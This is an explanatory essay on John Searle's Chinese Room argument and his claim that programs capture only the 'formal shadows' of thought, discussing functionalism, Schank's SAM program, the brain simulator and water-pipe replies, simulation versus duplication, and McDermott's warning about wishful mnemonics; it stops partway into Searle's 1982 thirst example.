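# Searle's objection that computers handle only the formal shadows of thought

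## What Searle was arguing against in 1980

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025), who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, devised the Chinese Room thought experiment to show that running a computer program is never enough, by itself, for understanding or thinking. He presented it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a paper in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The journal printed the paper with comments from 27 researchers in cognitive science and Searle's replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Near the end of the paper, Searle says his opponents trace the shadows that cognition casts and take them for the real thing.

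### Strong and weak AI

Searle was arguing against strong AI, his name for the claim that running the right program is enough by itself for having a mind. On this view, a computer running that program literally understands things, and the program explains how people understand them. Strong AI goes naturally with computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so that whatever carries out the right computation thinks. Searle accepts what he calls weak AI, the use of computers to study the mind. For example, a psychologist can write a theory of memory as a program, which forces the theory to be precise, and then compare the program's output with what people do. The terms "strong" and "weak" distinguish claims about computers, not how capable the computers are.

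The belief that it is raining can illustrate a few more terms the argument needs. The belief is about the weather, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality (the word has no special connection with intending to do something). Searle defines it as the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at objects and states of affairs in the world. Beliefs and desires have intentionality, but a vague anxiety about nothing in particular does not. The content of the belief is what the person believes, that it is raining, and it determines what the weather must be like for the belief to be true.

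The belief that it is raining can be written down as "it is raining", a row of letters that a machine can store, copy and compare with other rows whatever the weather. A formal symbol is a mark that one identifies and handles by its shape alone. Syntax consists of such shapes and the rules for handling them. One syntactic rule, for example, is to write "the street is wet" when given the rows "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet". Someone who knew no English could follow this rule by matching letters. Semantics concerns what the symbols mean, in this case that water is falling from the sky. A French speaker can have the same belief and express it as "il pleut". Searle infers that the belief itself has no formal shape, because it has indefinitely many expressions in different languages.

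### Mind as program, brain as hardware

According to Searle, strong AI assumes that the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware. The same chess program can run on machines with different parts, and a programmer can understand the program without knowing what those parts are. If minds relate to brains in the same way, psychologists can work out how the mind operates without studying neurons. By 1980 this idea had support from philosophy and computer science.

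The philosophical support came from functionalism, which holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. In *The nature of mental states*, which Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* dates to 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, not a physical-chemical state of its brain. Putnam borrowed the idea of such a state from the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, in which a control unit with a fixed number of states reads and writes symbols on a tape. In Putnam's version, senses and limbs replace the tape. For each combination of state and sensory input, a "machine table" gives the probabilities of the next state and of the organism's movements, without specifying what the states are made of.

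Block's *What is functionalism* gives a small example. A machine in state P that receives a "1" emits "Odd" and goes into state Q. If it receives another "1" in Q, it emits "Even" and returns to P. Being in P is just having that place in the pattern. For a functionalist, the belief that it is raining is the same sort of state on a larger scale. Rain on the window tends to produce it, and together with a wish to stay dry, it tends to make a person pick up an umbrella.

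Putnam's case for functionalism rests largely on comparisons between species. If pain were a physical-chemical state of the brain, then mammals, reptiles, molluscs and any extraterrestrials that feel pain would all have to share that state. If even one psychological state, such as hunger, had different physical correlates in a mammal and an octopus, the theory that every psychological state is a brain state would be false, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists. He offered functionalism as an empirical hypothesis and admitted that it was vague. He also noted that it requires so little of the material that a body together with a soul, if there are souls, could satisfy a machine table.

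Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reached a similar view by building programs. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols), combines them into larger expressions, and has processes for creating, modifying, copying and destroying those expressions. General-purpose computers closely resemble such systems. Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence, people included, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system (necessity), and that a large enough system of this kind could show general intelligence if organised further in the right way (sufficiency).

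Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is weaker than strong AI. It concerns observable intelligent action, and they said that evidence could overturn it. Searle takes the stronger claim from their other work. He cites a 1963 paper in which, he reports, they claim that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as humans, and a 1979 lecture in which Newell says that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system.

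Newell and Simon did not accept that their symbols were meaningless, either. In their account, formal logic had advanced by treating proof as a game with meaningless tokens, and programming since 1956 had added what they called designation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. By that definition, a stored symbol could designate the rain. But in the early programs they describe, the symbols mostly designated other symbol structures in the same memory, and it is hard to see how that alone could connect any of them with the rain.

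### Schank's story programs

Searle used as his example the programs of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which he knew better than similar work. He explained their purpose with two stories. In the first, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the second, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, readers answer "no" for the first story and "yes" for the second, although neither story mentions eating.

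The Yale group's program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) produced answers of this sort from stored "scripts". *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the term for knowledge about everyday situations. The lecture slides *Understanding Connected Text* give a simple restaurant script with seven events: go to the restaurant, be seated, read the menu, order, eat, pay, leave. The events have slots for the customer, the staff and the food, with default fillers for any slot that a story leaves empty. The script also contains causal links between events and a ranking of goals, with eating at the top.

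Lehnert, in *What Makes SAM Run?*, gives a sample session from Yale. John goes to a restaurant, the hostess seats him and gives him a menu, he orders lobster, the service is quick, he leaves a large tip and goes. To the question "What did John eat?" SAM printed "Lobster". In outline, the program got there as follows:

1. SAM converted each sentence into a standard notation for events and matched the result against the patterns in the restaurant script.
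2. The sentence about ordering matched the script's ordering event, which put "lobster" in the slot for food.
3. The sentences about the tip and the departure matched events near the end of the script. SAM filled in the expected events in between, so its record of the story now included John eating the lobster.
4. The question matched that added event, and SAM printed what was in the food slot.

SAM used other parts of the script to answer other questions. Asked why the hostess gave John a menu, it looked up the goal that getting a menu serves and printed "So John could order". The script also had alternative paths for problems such as a restaurant with no free table. *Understanding Connected Text* reproduces a session very close to Searle's own example, in which a hamburger arrives burnt and John leaves. According to SAM's output, John did not eat the hamburger because it was overdone and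 did not pay because he was angry.

It is not entirely clear how much the Yale group claimed for this work. Schank and Abelson describe SAM as able to use scripts "to understand", while Lehnert writes more cautiously that it "models processes in story understanding". Searle says in a note that he does not attribute strong AI to Schank himself. He argues against two claims he attributes to partisans of strong AI: that the machine literally understands the story, and that what the machine and its program do explains how people understand it.

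Searle's argument assumes a program that makes no mistakes, and he does not use the actual programs' mistakes as evidence. FRUMP, another script program, made one when it processed a headline saying that the Pope's death had shaken the Western Hemisphere and reported an earthquake.

### The Chinese Room

Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory describes. To test strong AI, he therefore imagines himself in the computer's place. The substitution is legitimate because a person can run a program by hand. Turing had already written a chess program for a "paper machine", his term for a person following written instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this person need not know the instructions are about chess.

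Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and is not confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating the two. He understands the rules as well as any native English speaker, and he identifies the Chinese symbols purely by shape. Finally, he receives a third batch and follows more English rules to correlate it with the first two and choose which Chinese symbols to hand back.

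The people outside have names for all these things, which Searle in the room does not know:

| What Searle has in the room | What the people outside call it | In the hamburger example |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese writing | The script | What usually happens in restaurants |
| Second batch | The story | The man and the burned hamburger |
| Third batch | The questions | "Did the man eat the hamburger?" |
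| The symbols he hands back | The answers | "No, he did not" |
| The rules in English | The program | SAM's instructions |

They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Eventually he follows the rules so quickly, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from those of a native speaker. Although his answers in the two languages are equally good, he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, whereas he is only matching shapes when the story is in Chinese. He might receive a slip of paper with the Chinese for "it is raining" and return a sensible remark about umbrellas without acquiring any belief about the weather.

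### What Searle concludes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the argument into three steps, which come to this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" is needed because a native speaker of Chinese could also run the program and would understand the stories, but not because of running it. Searle regards the second step as obvious from the thought experiment. He then applies the result to Schank's computer because, he argues, it has nothing that he lacks in the room. Many critics agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese but deny that this settles the matter. According to the systems reply, for instance, the whole system that includes the man is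 what understands.

Searle concludes that a computer understands nothing, just like a car or an adding machine. He does not grant it even the partial understanding he has of German. He means this to hold for every program, since a person could follow any set of formal rules without understanding what the symbols mean. It follows that the Turing test, on which a computer counts as intelligent if it can pass for a human in written conversation, does not test understanding. Programs better than SAM, including today's large language models, do not refute him merely by answering well, because he granted perfect answers at the start.

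Searle makes a weaker claim about whether the program explains human understanding. The program runs in the Chinese room without producing understanding, so it is not sufficient for understanding. Searle concedes that it could still be part of what happens when people understand English, and says only that nobody has given the slightest reason to believe that it is.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because brains are, in his view, machines that think. He regards it as an empirical question whether something with a different chemistry could think too. But he denies that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. A program's symbols, he argues, have a syntax but no semantics, and any meaning people find in the output comes from the people who write and use the program. A brain, he holds, produces intentionality through its causal powers, the things it can bring about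 as a physical organ, and a program can run on hardware that has none of those powers.

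## What Searle said about shadows

Searle's remark about shadows is two sentences long. It comes after he has answered his critics, at the end of a passage on what a person who understands English has that a computer running a program lacks. Searle writes that what matters about the brain's operations is their actual properties, not "the formal shadow cast by the sequence of synapses". He then complains that defenders of strong AI, in every argument he has seen, draw an outline around "the shadows cast by cognition" and claim that the shadows are the real thing. The phrase "formal shadows of thought" is a paraphrase that joins these two expressions and does not occur in the paper.

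A synapse is a junction where one nerve cell, or neuron, passes a signal to another. Synapses do not fire, so "the sequence of synapses" must be short for the sequence of neuron firings at the synapses, which Searle discusses earlier in the paper. Someone could write that sequence as a very long list: neuron 1 fires, then neurons 7 and 12, and so on. The list gives the formal shadow of the process, which is the pattern that remains when a description leaves out the physical causes and effects. It omits, for example, the chemicals that carry a signal across the synapse.

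Searle does not explain the image, but it fits his view. A cat's shadow has the cat's outline but not its warmth or weight, and a piece of cardboard could cast the same shadow. Searle thinks something quite unlike a brain could likewise have the brain's formal pattern. His remark about cognition is broader than his remark about synapses because it also applies to Schank's programs, which copied nothing at the level of neurons and traced only the steps a reader might take in understanding a story. Searle makes the same objection to both kinds of program because he regards cognition as a product of the brain.

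### A program that copies every neuron

Searle mentions synapses because of an objection he calls the brain simulator reply, which he had heard at Berkeley and M.I.T. Instead of Schank's restaurant scripts, its supporters imagine a program that simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading stories in Chinese and answering questions about them. The machine receives the same stories and questions, goes through the same sequence and produces the same answers. It could run many programs in parallel, as the brain presumably does. The supporters argue that anyone who denies that this machine understands the stories would also have to deny that the Chinese speaker understands them, because the two have the same program at the level of the synapses.

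This is a harder case for Searle than SAM was, because nobody can object that people do not work that way. He first remarks that it is an odd reply for a defender of strong AI, since the attraction of strong AI was that psychologists could learn how the mind works without learning how the brain works. Nobody would bother with AI if it required neurophysiology first. The remark does not show that the reply is wrong, because a defender of strong AI could say that copying a brain is a slow but reliable way to find the right program.

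Searle's main answer is another thought experiment, in which the man operates an elaborate set of water pipes instead of shuffling symbols. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in a program, written in English, which valves to open and close. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. After the man has turned the right valves, the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he calls it absurd to suppose that they understand it together. In any case, he adds, the man could in principle memorise the structure of the pipes and carry out all the "firings" in his imagination.

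Searle concludes that the brain simulator is "simulating the wrong things about the brain". It reproduces the formal structure of the neuron firings but lacks the brain's causal properties, by which he mainly means the ability to produce intentional states. He offers the water pipes as proof that the formal structure can exist without those properties.

The proof works only for readers who already agree that the man and the pipes together understand nothing. A set of pipes with a connection for every synapse in a human brain would be far larger than anything people have built, and intuitions about plumbing may not apply to it. In a brain, the firing of one neuron helps cause the next to fire. In Searle's example, the man turns each valve because of what he reads in the program, and Searle does not say whether the water in one pipe affects any other valve. If it does not, the pipes copy the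 order of the firings but not the brain's causal organisation, the pattern of which parts affect which others. A defender of the brain simulator could ask for pipes in which the water itself opens the next valve. Searle would presumably reject those pipes too, because he considers water pipes the wrong kind of stuff to have intentionality.

### What a formal pattern can cause

Shortly before the remark about shadows, Searle says that formal properties by themselves have only one causal power, which is "to produce the next stage of the formalism" when a machine is running.

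Block's two-state machine, for example, responds to a "1" in state P by outputting "Odd" and going into state Q. An engineer could build it from electrical relays or water pipes, and a clerk could do the same job using a card marked P on one side and Q on the other. The relays will give off heat, the pipes may leak and the clerk will get bored. The machine's table guarantees only that "Odd" and Q follow, which are themselves items in the table. It doesn't guarantee the heat, the leaks or the boredom.

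Searle's reason is that a formal model can always run on different hardware. If the relays give off heat and the clerk does not, the heat cannot be due to the table they share. He applies the same reasoning to understanding. Suppose that by some miracle the brains of Chinese speakers ran exactly Schank's program. English speakers, water pipes and computers could run it too, without understanding Chinese. The Chinese speakers' understanding would therefore have to come from something about them other than the program.

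The image of the shadow is slightly misleading here. The shadow of a hammer does not drive in the shadow of a nail, and the shadows move only because the real hammer does. In a running computer, however, each physical state causes the next. Searle allows for this with his exception, so the disagreement is over whether that power is enough for thought. According to computationalism, thinking consists of the right states producing one another in the right order. If so, thinking needs only the power to produce the next stage. Searle, by contrast, regards thought as a further effect of the physical process, just as heat is a further effect of the relays. Moving the program to other hardware cannot settle which view is right, because Searle assumes that some of the systems running the program understand nothing.

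### Where the comparison with hardware breaks down

Searle thinks the separation of program from hardware, which made strong AI attractive, is also fatal to it. He gives three reasons why the mind does not relate to the brain as a program relates to hardware.

One reason is that a program can run on absurd things. In Scientific American in 1990, Searle gave an example of a rule from Turing's theory of computers, under which the machine writes a 0, moves one square left along its tape and erases a 1. Almost anything that lasts long enough can serve as the tape. In the 1980 paper, Searle cited the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. A sheet with a stone on it might count as a 1, for instance, and an empty sheet as a 0. The program for Chinese stories could run on such a computer or on a set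 of wind machines, and according to Searle neither would understand Chinese.

A consistent defender of strong AI will reply that enough toilet paper and stones, moved in the right way for long enough, would understand Chinese. This is very hard to believe, but it is also surprising that wet grey tissue can think. Searle's certainty that stones cannot think is also hard to reconcile with his view that experience must settle which materials can produce thought. Perhaps he thinks ordinary experience of stones has already settled the matter.

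Another reason is that Searle holds that content, not form, defines an intentional state. He mentions two features that a formal shape lacks, conditions of satisfaction and direction of fit. A belief's conditions of satisfaction are the conditions that would make it true. Direction of fit is the difference between a belief and a wish. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so someone who believes that it is raining is wrong if the sun is shining. Someone who wishes that it were raining has made no mistake on a sunny day, because the weather would have to change to fit the wish. The letters "it is raining" could stand for either the belief or the wish.

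A programmer could store the letters in one list for beliefs and in another for wishes, and have the machine use the lists differently. A functionalist would say that this kind of difference in use makes one state a belief and another a wish. Searle would see only another difference in form. He supports his view by observing that one belief can be expressed in indefinitely many ways in different languages. This does not help him much, because programmers can also express one algorithm in many programming languages, and an algorithm is purely formal. The important difference must therefore be that the belief is about the rain.

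Searle's remaining reason is that mental states are a product of the brain's operation, whereas a program is not in that way a product of the computer. A programmer writes the program, perhaps before the computer exists, and it is the same program even if nobody ever runs it. Nobody writes a belief and then installs it in a brain. This seems the weakest of his reasons, because it compares the mind with the written program, whereas defenders of strong AI ascribe a mind to a computer that is running the program. The computer does produce the run, so Searle would have to show that the run is not mental, which is the point in dispute.

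### Simulation and duplication

Searle next asks why so many people have believed that programs could constitute mental processes. He admits that he does not really know, since nobody makes the same mistake about the many other things computers simulate. No one supposes that a simulated five-alarm fire will burn the neighbourhood down, or that a simulated rainstorm will leave everyone drenched. Simulation requires only the right input and output and a program that turns the input into the output, whereas duplication means producing the process itself, with its effects. Some people concede that it would be very hard to make a computer feel pain or fall in love. Searle answers that pain and love are neither harder nor easier than cognition, because the computer would only simulate all three.

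He later adds two examples from biology, saying that a computer simulation of the formal sequences in lactation or photosynthesis will not produce milk or sugar. These comparisons are closer to his own theory than the fire and the rainstorm, because he thinks intentionality is also a biological phenomenon and is as likely as lactation to depend on its specific biochemistry. But they also assume that thought, like milk, is a product distinct from the pattern of the process that makes it, which his opponents deny.

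A physical model can duplicate some of the effects of the thing it models. A film crew with hoses can soak an actor as thoroughly as rain, but a weather forecaster's program cannot. Searle told one of the 1980 commentators that a "simulation" will reproduce the effects if it works at a low enough level to reproduce the causes and not merely describe them. Whitmer quotes this reply in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, a defence of Searle.

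Whitmer applies this to silicon chips that each do the job of one neuron in a brain. A chip receives signals from the neurons around it and sends signals back, so it has some of the original neuron's effects. A programmer could write a program that represents the chip's open and closed gates as ones and zeros, but according to Whitmer, this program only describes what the chip does. The neurons next to the chip respond to electrical changes and would not respond to a printed row of ones and zeros.

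Many cognitive scientists say that brains and computers both process information, whereas fires and rainstorms do not, so a computer running the brain's program would be doing what the brain does. Searle replies that "information processing" has two senses. In the first, people process information when they do arithmetic or answer questions about a story, because they know what the symbols mean. A computer that prints "4" in response to "2 plus 2 equals?" does not, because it does not know that "4" means four. In the second, looser sense, anything processes information if an observer can describe it as taking information in, transforming it and giving information out. Computers qualify in this sense, but so do stomachs, typewriters and rainstorms.

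These may not be the only two senses. Newell and Simon's designation, for instance, requires a symbol to connect the system's behaviour with an object. This connection is less than knowing what the symbol means, but it does not seem to depend on how an observer describes the system. Searle would have to show separately that such a connection is not enough for thought.

### The charge of dualism

Searle also suspects that supporters of strong AI are dualists without knowing it. He accuses them of treating the brain's physical properties as having no essential bearing on what makes a state mental, not of holding the best-known form of dualism, René Descartes's view that mind and body are two different substances. Under their theory, he says, the program of the mind could run on an electronic machine, a Cartesian soul or a Hegelian world spirit. He says he was most surprised, in his discussions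 with AI researchers, that many of them were quite shocked by his idea that human mental phenomena might depend on the physical and chemical properties of human brains.

According to Searle, strong AI requires the mind to be both conceptually and empirically independent of the brain. Conceptual independence, the weaker requirement, means roughly that the idea of a thinking thing without a brain contains no contradiction. Empirical independence means that thinking does not in fact depend on anything peculiar to brains. If it did, a better program could not supply what was missing.

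Functionalists would not dispute much of this description. Putnam had noted that a body together with a soul could satisfy a machine table. But the view probably should not be called dualism. Clocks can run on pendulums, springs or quartz crystals, and nobody concludes that timekeeping is independent of the physical world. A functionalist can likewise say that every actual mind is physical, although minds need not all be made of the same material. Searle himself comes close to this when he says that Martians might have intentionality even though their brains are made of different stuff. His charge is serious only if thought depends on physical properties that a program does not specify, and he still has to show that thought does.

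### What Searle concedes

In a series of questions and answers, Searle grants that people are thinking machines and that a man-made machine could think too, if someone could build one with a nervous system sufficiently like a human one. He reasons that exactly duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects. He compares asking whether a different chemistry would also work to asking whether photosynthesis could take place without chlorophyll. He even agrees that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything that can correctly be described as running a program, because people run any number of programs in that sense. He denies only that something could think solely because it runs the right program.

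He responds the same way to what he calls the many mansions reply, another objection from Berkeley. Its supporters say that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes thought requires, and that these devices will be artificial intelligence. Searle has no real objection to that, but he points out that the supporters have redefined artificial intelligence as whatever artificially produces cognition and abandoned the precise claim he was attacking.

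A machine could therefore run a program and also think, if its hardware had the right causal powers. Searle argues that Schank's computer understands nothing because it has nothing that he lacks in the Chinese room. But although the computer has the same program, its hardware is different, so he must also assume that the hardware produces no understanding of its own. This assumption is plausible for a computer of the 1970s, but it does not follow from anything he says about programs.

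Searle says little about what the right causal powers are. In the paper's abstract, he writes that anything able to produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he calls this a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce it. The claim is trivial if "equal" means equal only in the power to produce intentionality, just as an aeroplane shares a bird's power to fly but not its power to lay eggs. But he does not say which properties of neurons give the brain its power to produce thought, so his readers cannot tell what to look for in a machine.

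Searle's remarks about animals show how he would decide whether something has mental states. He says that people attribute mental states to apes and dogs because they cannot make sense of the animals' behaviour otherwise, and because the animals are made of similar stuff, with eyes, noses and skin. People would make the same assumption about a robot that behaved like a person, but in his view they should drop it if they learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. These tests would not help much with a silicon brain, because it would not be made of similar stuff, and an engineer might well be able to describe its behaviour with a program even if it did think.

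Whitmer tries to fill the gap by proposing that the parts of a thinking thing must interact electrically, much as the parts of a human brain do, though he then allows that magnetic or optical interaction might also work. He also believes Searle would accept that a brain could keep its intentional states after silicon chips had replaced every neuron, since the causal relations between the parts would be intact. If Whitmer is right about this, it is hard to see why biochemistry should matter at all. The brain's causal organisation would matter instead, and Searle's position would be much closer to functionalism than he wants.

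### The shadow claim and the Chinese Room

The shadow claim concerns what a formal description leaves out, which makes it different from the Chinese Room, which concerns what a person who follows rules understands. The shadow claim does not require a person in a room, and it extends beyond language and even minds to processes such as digestion, where a formal description leaves out the acid.

Searle's objection about shadows also rests on different evidence from the Chinese Room, where he relies on his own knowledge that he understands no Chinese. He cannot learn in that way what a sequence of neuron firings has that a list of the firings lacks, so he relies instead on the general fact that brains produce thought, and on examples such as the water pipes.

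The shadow claim alone is a weak objection to strong AI, because every description leaves something out, and what matters is whether thought needs what a formal description omits. A poem reprinted in different ink is still the same poem, whereas a simulation of rain has no water. The fact that brains produce thought does not show which of these cases thought resembles, because brains might produce it through their organisation. In the 1980 paper, Searle responds with cases, such as the Chinese Room and its water-pipe variant, in which the formal pattern is present but, he says, understanding is absent.

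Neuroscience may not be able to offer independent support for Searle's objection. Suppose thought required some chemical property of neurons in addition to the right pattern of firing. A person who lost that property but kept the same pattern of firing would stop thinking. The same signals would still reach the person's muscles, including those used in speech, so the person would go on talking as before, and it is hard to see what observation could show that the thinking had stopped.

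The Chinese Room depends less on the shadow claim. If the man runs the program and neither he nor anything else in the room thereby understands Chinese, then running the program is not enough for understanding, even if Searle is wrong about biochemistry. Supporters of the systems reply say that something else in the room does understand, but Searle can answer them without mentioning causal powers, by having the man memorise the rules. The thought experiment cannot by itself explain its result, however. Searle asks what he has in the case of English that he lacks in the case of Chinese, and why nobody could give it to a machine. He answers only after dealing with his critics' replies, in the passage on causal powers that ends with the shadows.

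## Describing a thought and having its causes

Searle's remarks about causal powers suggest an argument against strong AI that does not need the Chinese Room. It starts from the difference between describing a thought and having what produces one:

1. A program specifies only formal operations.
2. A specification of formal operations can at most describe a thought, by stating its content or by modelling the process that produces it.
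3. A description of a thing need not have that thing's causes.
4. A thought exists only where its causes, or others with equal powers, are at work.
5. Therefore, running a program is not by itself thinking.

A doctor's notes on a fever may record the patient's temperature and describe the infection behind it in great detail, but the notebook has neither the fever nor the infection. If thoughts are like fevers in this respect, a program for thinking only describes thought, however detailed the program is.

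### How much of the argument is Searle's

The conclusion and the premise that programs are formal are both close to Searle's own words. He calls the program "purely formal", and he writes in the abstract of the 1980 paper that instantiating a program (running it) is "never by itself a sufficient condition of intentionality". Premise 4 adapts another sentence of the abstract, about causal powers equal to the brain's.

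The two premises about description are a reconstruction. Searle writes of shadows and simulations, and his simulated fires and rainstorms support premise 3, but he does not argue in the paper that a program describes a thought. He comes closest in the reply to a commentator that Whitmer quotes, where he contrasts reproducing causes with merely describing them. In his view a computer's symbols "don't symbolize anything", and marks that symbolize nothing cannot describe anything, so he may have had reason to avoid the word. Premise 2 therefore has to be about what people can do with a program. A programmer can use it to describe a thought, as a doctor uses marks on paper to describe a fever.

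The order of the steps also differs from Searle's. In his abstract, Searle takes it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, and he relies on the Chinese Room to establish that running a program never is. He infers from these two premises that brains cannot produce intentionality by running a program. He then adds the claim about equal causal powers and infers that anyone trying to create intentionality artificially would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers and could not succeed just by designing programs.

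Searle makes the claim about programs near the beginning and supports it with the thought experiment. The numbered argument reaches that claim only at the end and has to support it with the premises about causes, so it relies on premise 4 much more than Searle relied on the sentence that premise comes from.

It is not clear that premise 4, which says that brain processes are sufficient for thought, supports Searle's objection. An aspirin may be enough to cure a headache, but so may a nap, and premise 4 likewise does not show that only brains can produce thought. Searle avoids this problem by requiring only that a thinking system have causal powers equal to the brain's, but a defender of strong AI can then accept premise 4 and add that a computer running the right program has those powers.

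### The sentence, the model and the process

Suppose a woman looks out of the window and comes to believe that it is raining. A program could contain either of two different "shadows" of her belief. One is the sentence "it is raining", which states what she believes, and the other is a model of what her neurons do while she comes to believe it. Neither is the same as the neurons firing in her head.

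The argument is strongest against the stored sentence. Programs like SAM worked with such items, for example the word "lobster" in the slot for food. A stored "it is raining" has the same content as the woman's belief, at least for people who can read it, but so does a newspaper's weather page, and nobody thinks the newspaper believes anything. Light from the wet street reached the woman's eyes and started a series of events in her brain. The sentence is in the computer because somebody typed it, and it would be there even if the sun were shining.

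SAM drew inferences from its sentences, and a functionalist might say that enough inferences of the right kind, together with senses and behaviour, would turn a stored sentence into a belief. But a script with seven restaurant events falls far short of that. Many functionalists could therefore accept Searle's verdict on SAM without giving up functionalism.

The neural model is harder to dismiss. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle accepts that a computer can simulate the brain's operations in the same sense that it can simulate weather systems, the New York stock market or airline flights over Latin America. He relies on Church's thesis, which he takes to mean that a digital computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a set of steps.

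A programmer who searched the neural model for the words "it is raining" might find only numbers, one for each neuron. The model describes the process behind the belief without stating the belief's content. Unlike the doctor's notes, it can also be run, and then the state that stands for one neuron helps cause the states that stand for others. The running model therefore has its own causal structure, which may be much like the woman's.

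Premise 3 does not show that these are the wrong causes. Under premise 3, a description may lack the causes of what it describes, but whether this one does depends on what causes thought. To count against the neural model, the argument needs a further premise that thought depends on something about neurons besides how they affect one another, perhaps their chemistry or the electrical fields around them. Searle believes something like this, but the difference between a description and the thing described is no evidence for it.

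Searle's own list of simulations includes the stock market, which is awkward for his argument. A simulated flight carries no passengers, but a stock market consists largely of changes to records of who owns what. If traders agreed to treat a simulation's records as binding, they would have a stock market. A defender of strong AI thinks thoughts are more like trades than flights. Searle could answer that a trade depends on what people agree to, whereas the woman's belief that it is raining does not. This is a good answer, but it concerns whether thoughts depend on observers, not whether they depend on chemistry.

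The brain process raises a question about what "causes" means in premise 4. Rain was one cause of the woman's belief, but she would have formed the same belief if a neighbour had been spraying the window with a hose. So the causes that premise 4 requires must be the events in her brain that produce the belief more directly, whatever set them off.

### Names that flatter a program

A stored sentence looks more like a belief than it should because it is in English. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) warned his colleagues about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, four years before Searle's paper. He was proud of the field's willingness to explore weird ideas, though he also placed the field on the border of "crackpottery".

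One of McDermott's complaints was about mnemonics, the names programmers use to remind themselves what each part of a program does. He says that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent", and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott says the researcher should call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) repeats the passage from an essay by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell.

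*Truly Part of You* gives another of McDermott's examples. Some AI programs represented knowledge as a semantic network, a set of named nodes with links between them. To represent that happiness is a state of mind, a programmer would link a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. The HAPPINESS node contains nothing except its name. McDermott proposed renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073. The program then records that happiness is a G1073, which he thought looked "much more dubious".

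Renaming a node everywhere it occurs doesn't change how the program works. If the program seems to understand less afterwards, the reader was misled by the names. In the rule about rain from the beginning of Searle's case, a programmer could write G0051 for "it is raining" and G0052 for "the street is wet", and the computer would still go from one to the other. The Chinese Room shows the reader a similar substitution, since Chinese characters mean as little to Searle as G0051 would.

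People credit machines with mental states even without such names. Searle points out that they say a door "knows when to open" because of its photoelectric cell, or that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. He says people do this because they extend their own intentionality to their tools, which they made for their own purposes. He thinks nothing follows from this about whether the door knows anything.

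McDermott's warning, however, is weaker than Searle's objection. "Until proven innocent" allows that the researcher might succeed and that G0034 might turn out to implement some part of understanding. Neurons don't have descriptive names either, and numbering them all would not show that the brain understands nothing. Renaming removes a bad reason for thinking that a program understands, but gives no reason to think that it doesn't. It also has no effect on the neural model, whose parts could be numbered from the start.

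### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who looks out and tells a friend "it is raining" uses the words to describe the weather. Someone who remarks that "it is raining" has eleven letters only mentions them, and the remark is true even on a sunny day. The American philosopher Arthur Danto took up this distinction in *The use and mention of terms and the simulation of linguistic understanding* (1980), his comment on Searle's paper.

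The distinction between using and mentioning a word fits the Chinese Room well. After enough practice, the man could know a great deal about Chinese characters, such as which ones have the most strokes and which ones usually follow which, and he could state all of it by mentioning the characters. The English rules he follows also only mention them, since they have the form "if you receive this shape, hand back that one". He can both use and mention English words, but he cannot use a Chinese character to say anything, although the people outside may think he is doing so.

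Giving the man in the Chinese room a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese would not help, because he would only have more characters to match. Searle says the computer that prints "4" likewise lacks more than information about how to interpret its symbols, since all it has is more symbols.

But the distinction does not explain what makes something a use of words rather than a mention. Perhaps using "it is raining" is partly a matter of saying it when rain is falling and reaching for an umbrella afterwards, so a robot with a camera and an arm might come to use the words. If using them also requires having a thought about the weather, then we have to know whether the robot thinks before we can say whether it uses words. The distinction does little to answer the neural model either, since individual neurons neither use words nor mention them.

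### The thirsty beer cans

In 1982 Searle applied his objection to thirst. He was reviewing *The Mind's I* in The New York Review of Books. The editors of that book, Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, had reprinted his 1980 paper and followed it with a "Reflection" meant to refute it. Thirst suited Searle's purpose because physiologists could say something about what causes it. In outline:

1. The kidneys secrete renin, an enzyme.
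2. Renin leads to the formation of another substance, angiotensin.
3. Angiotensin acts on the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain.
4. Neurons there fire, and the person feels thirsty.

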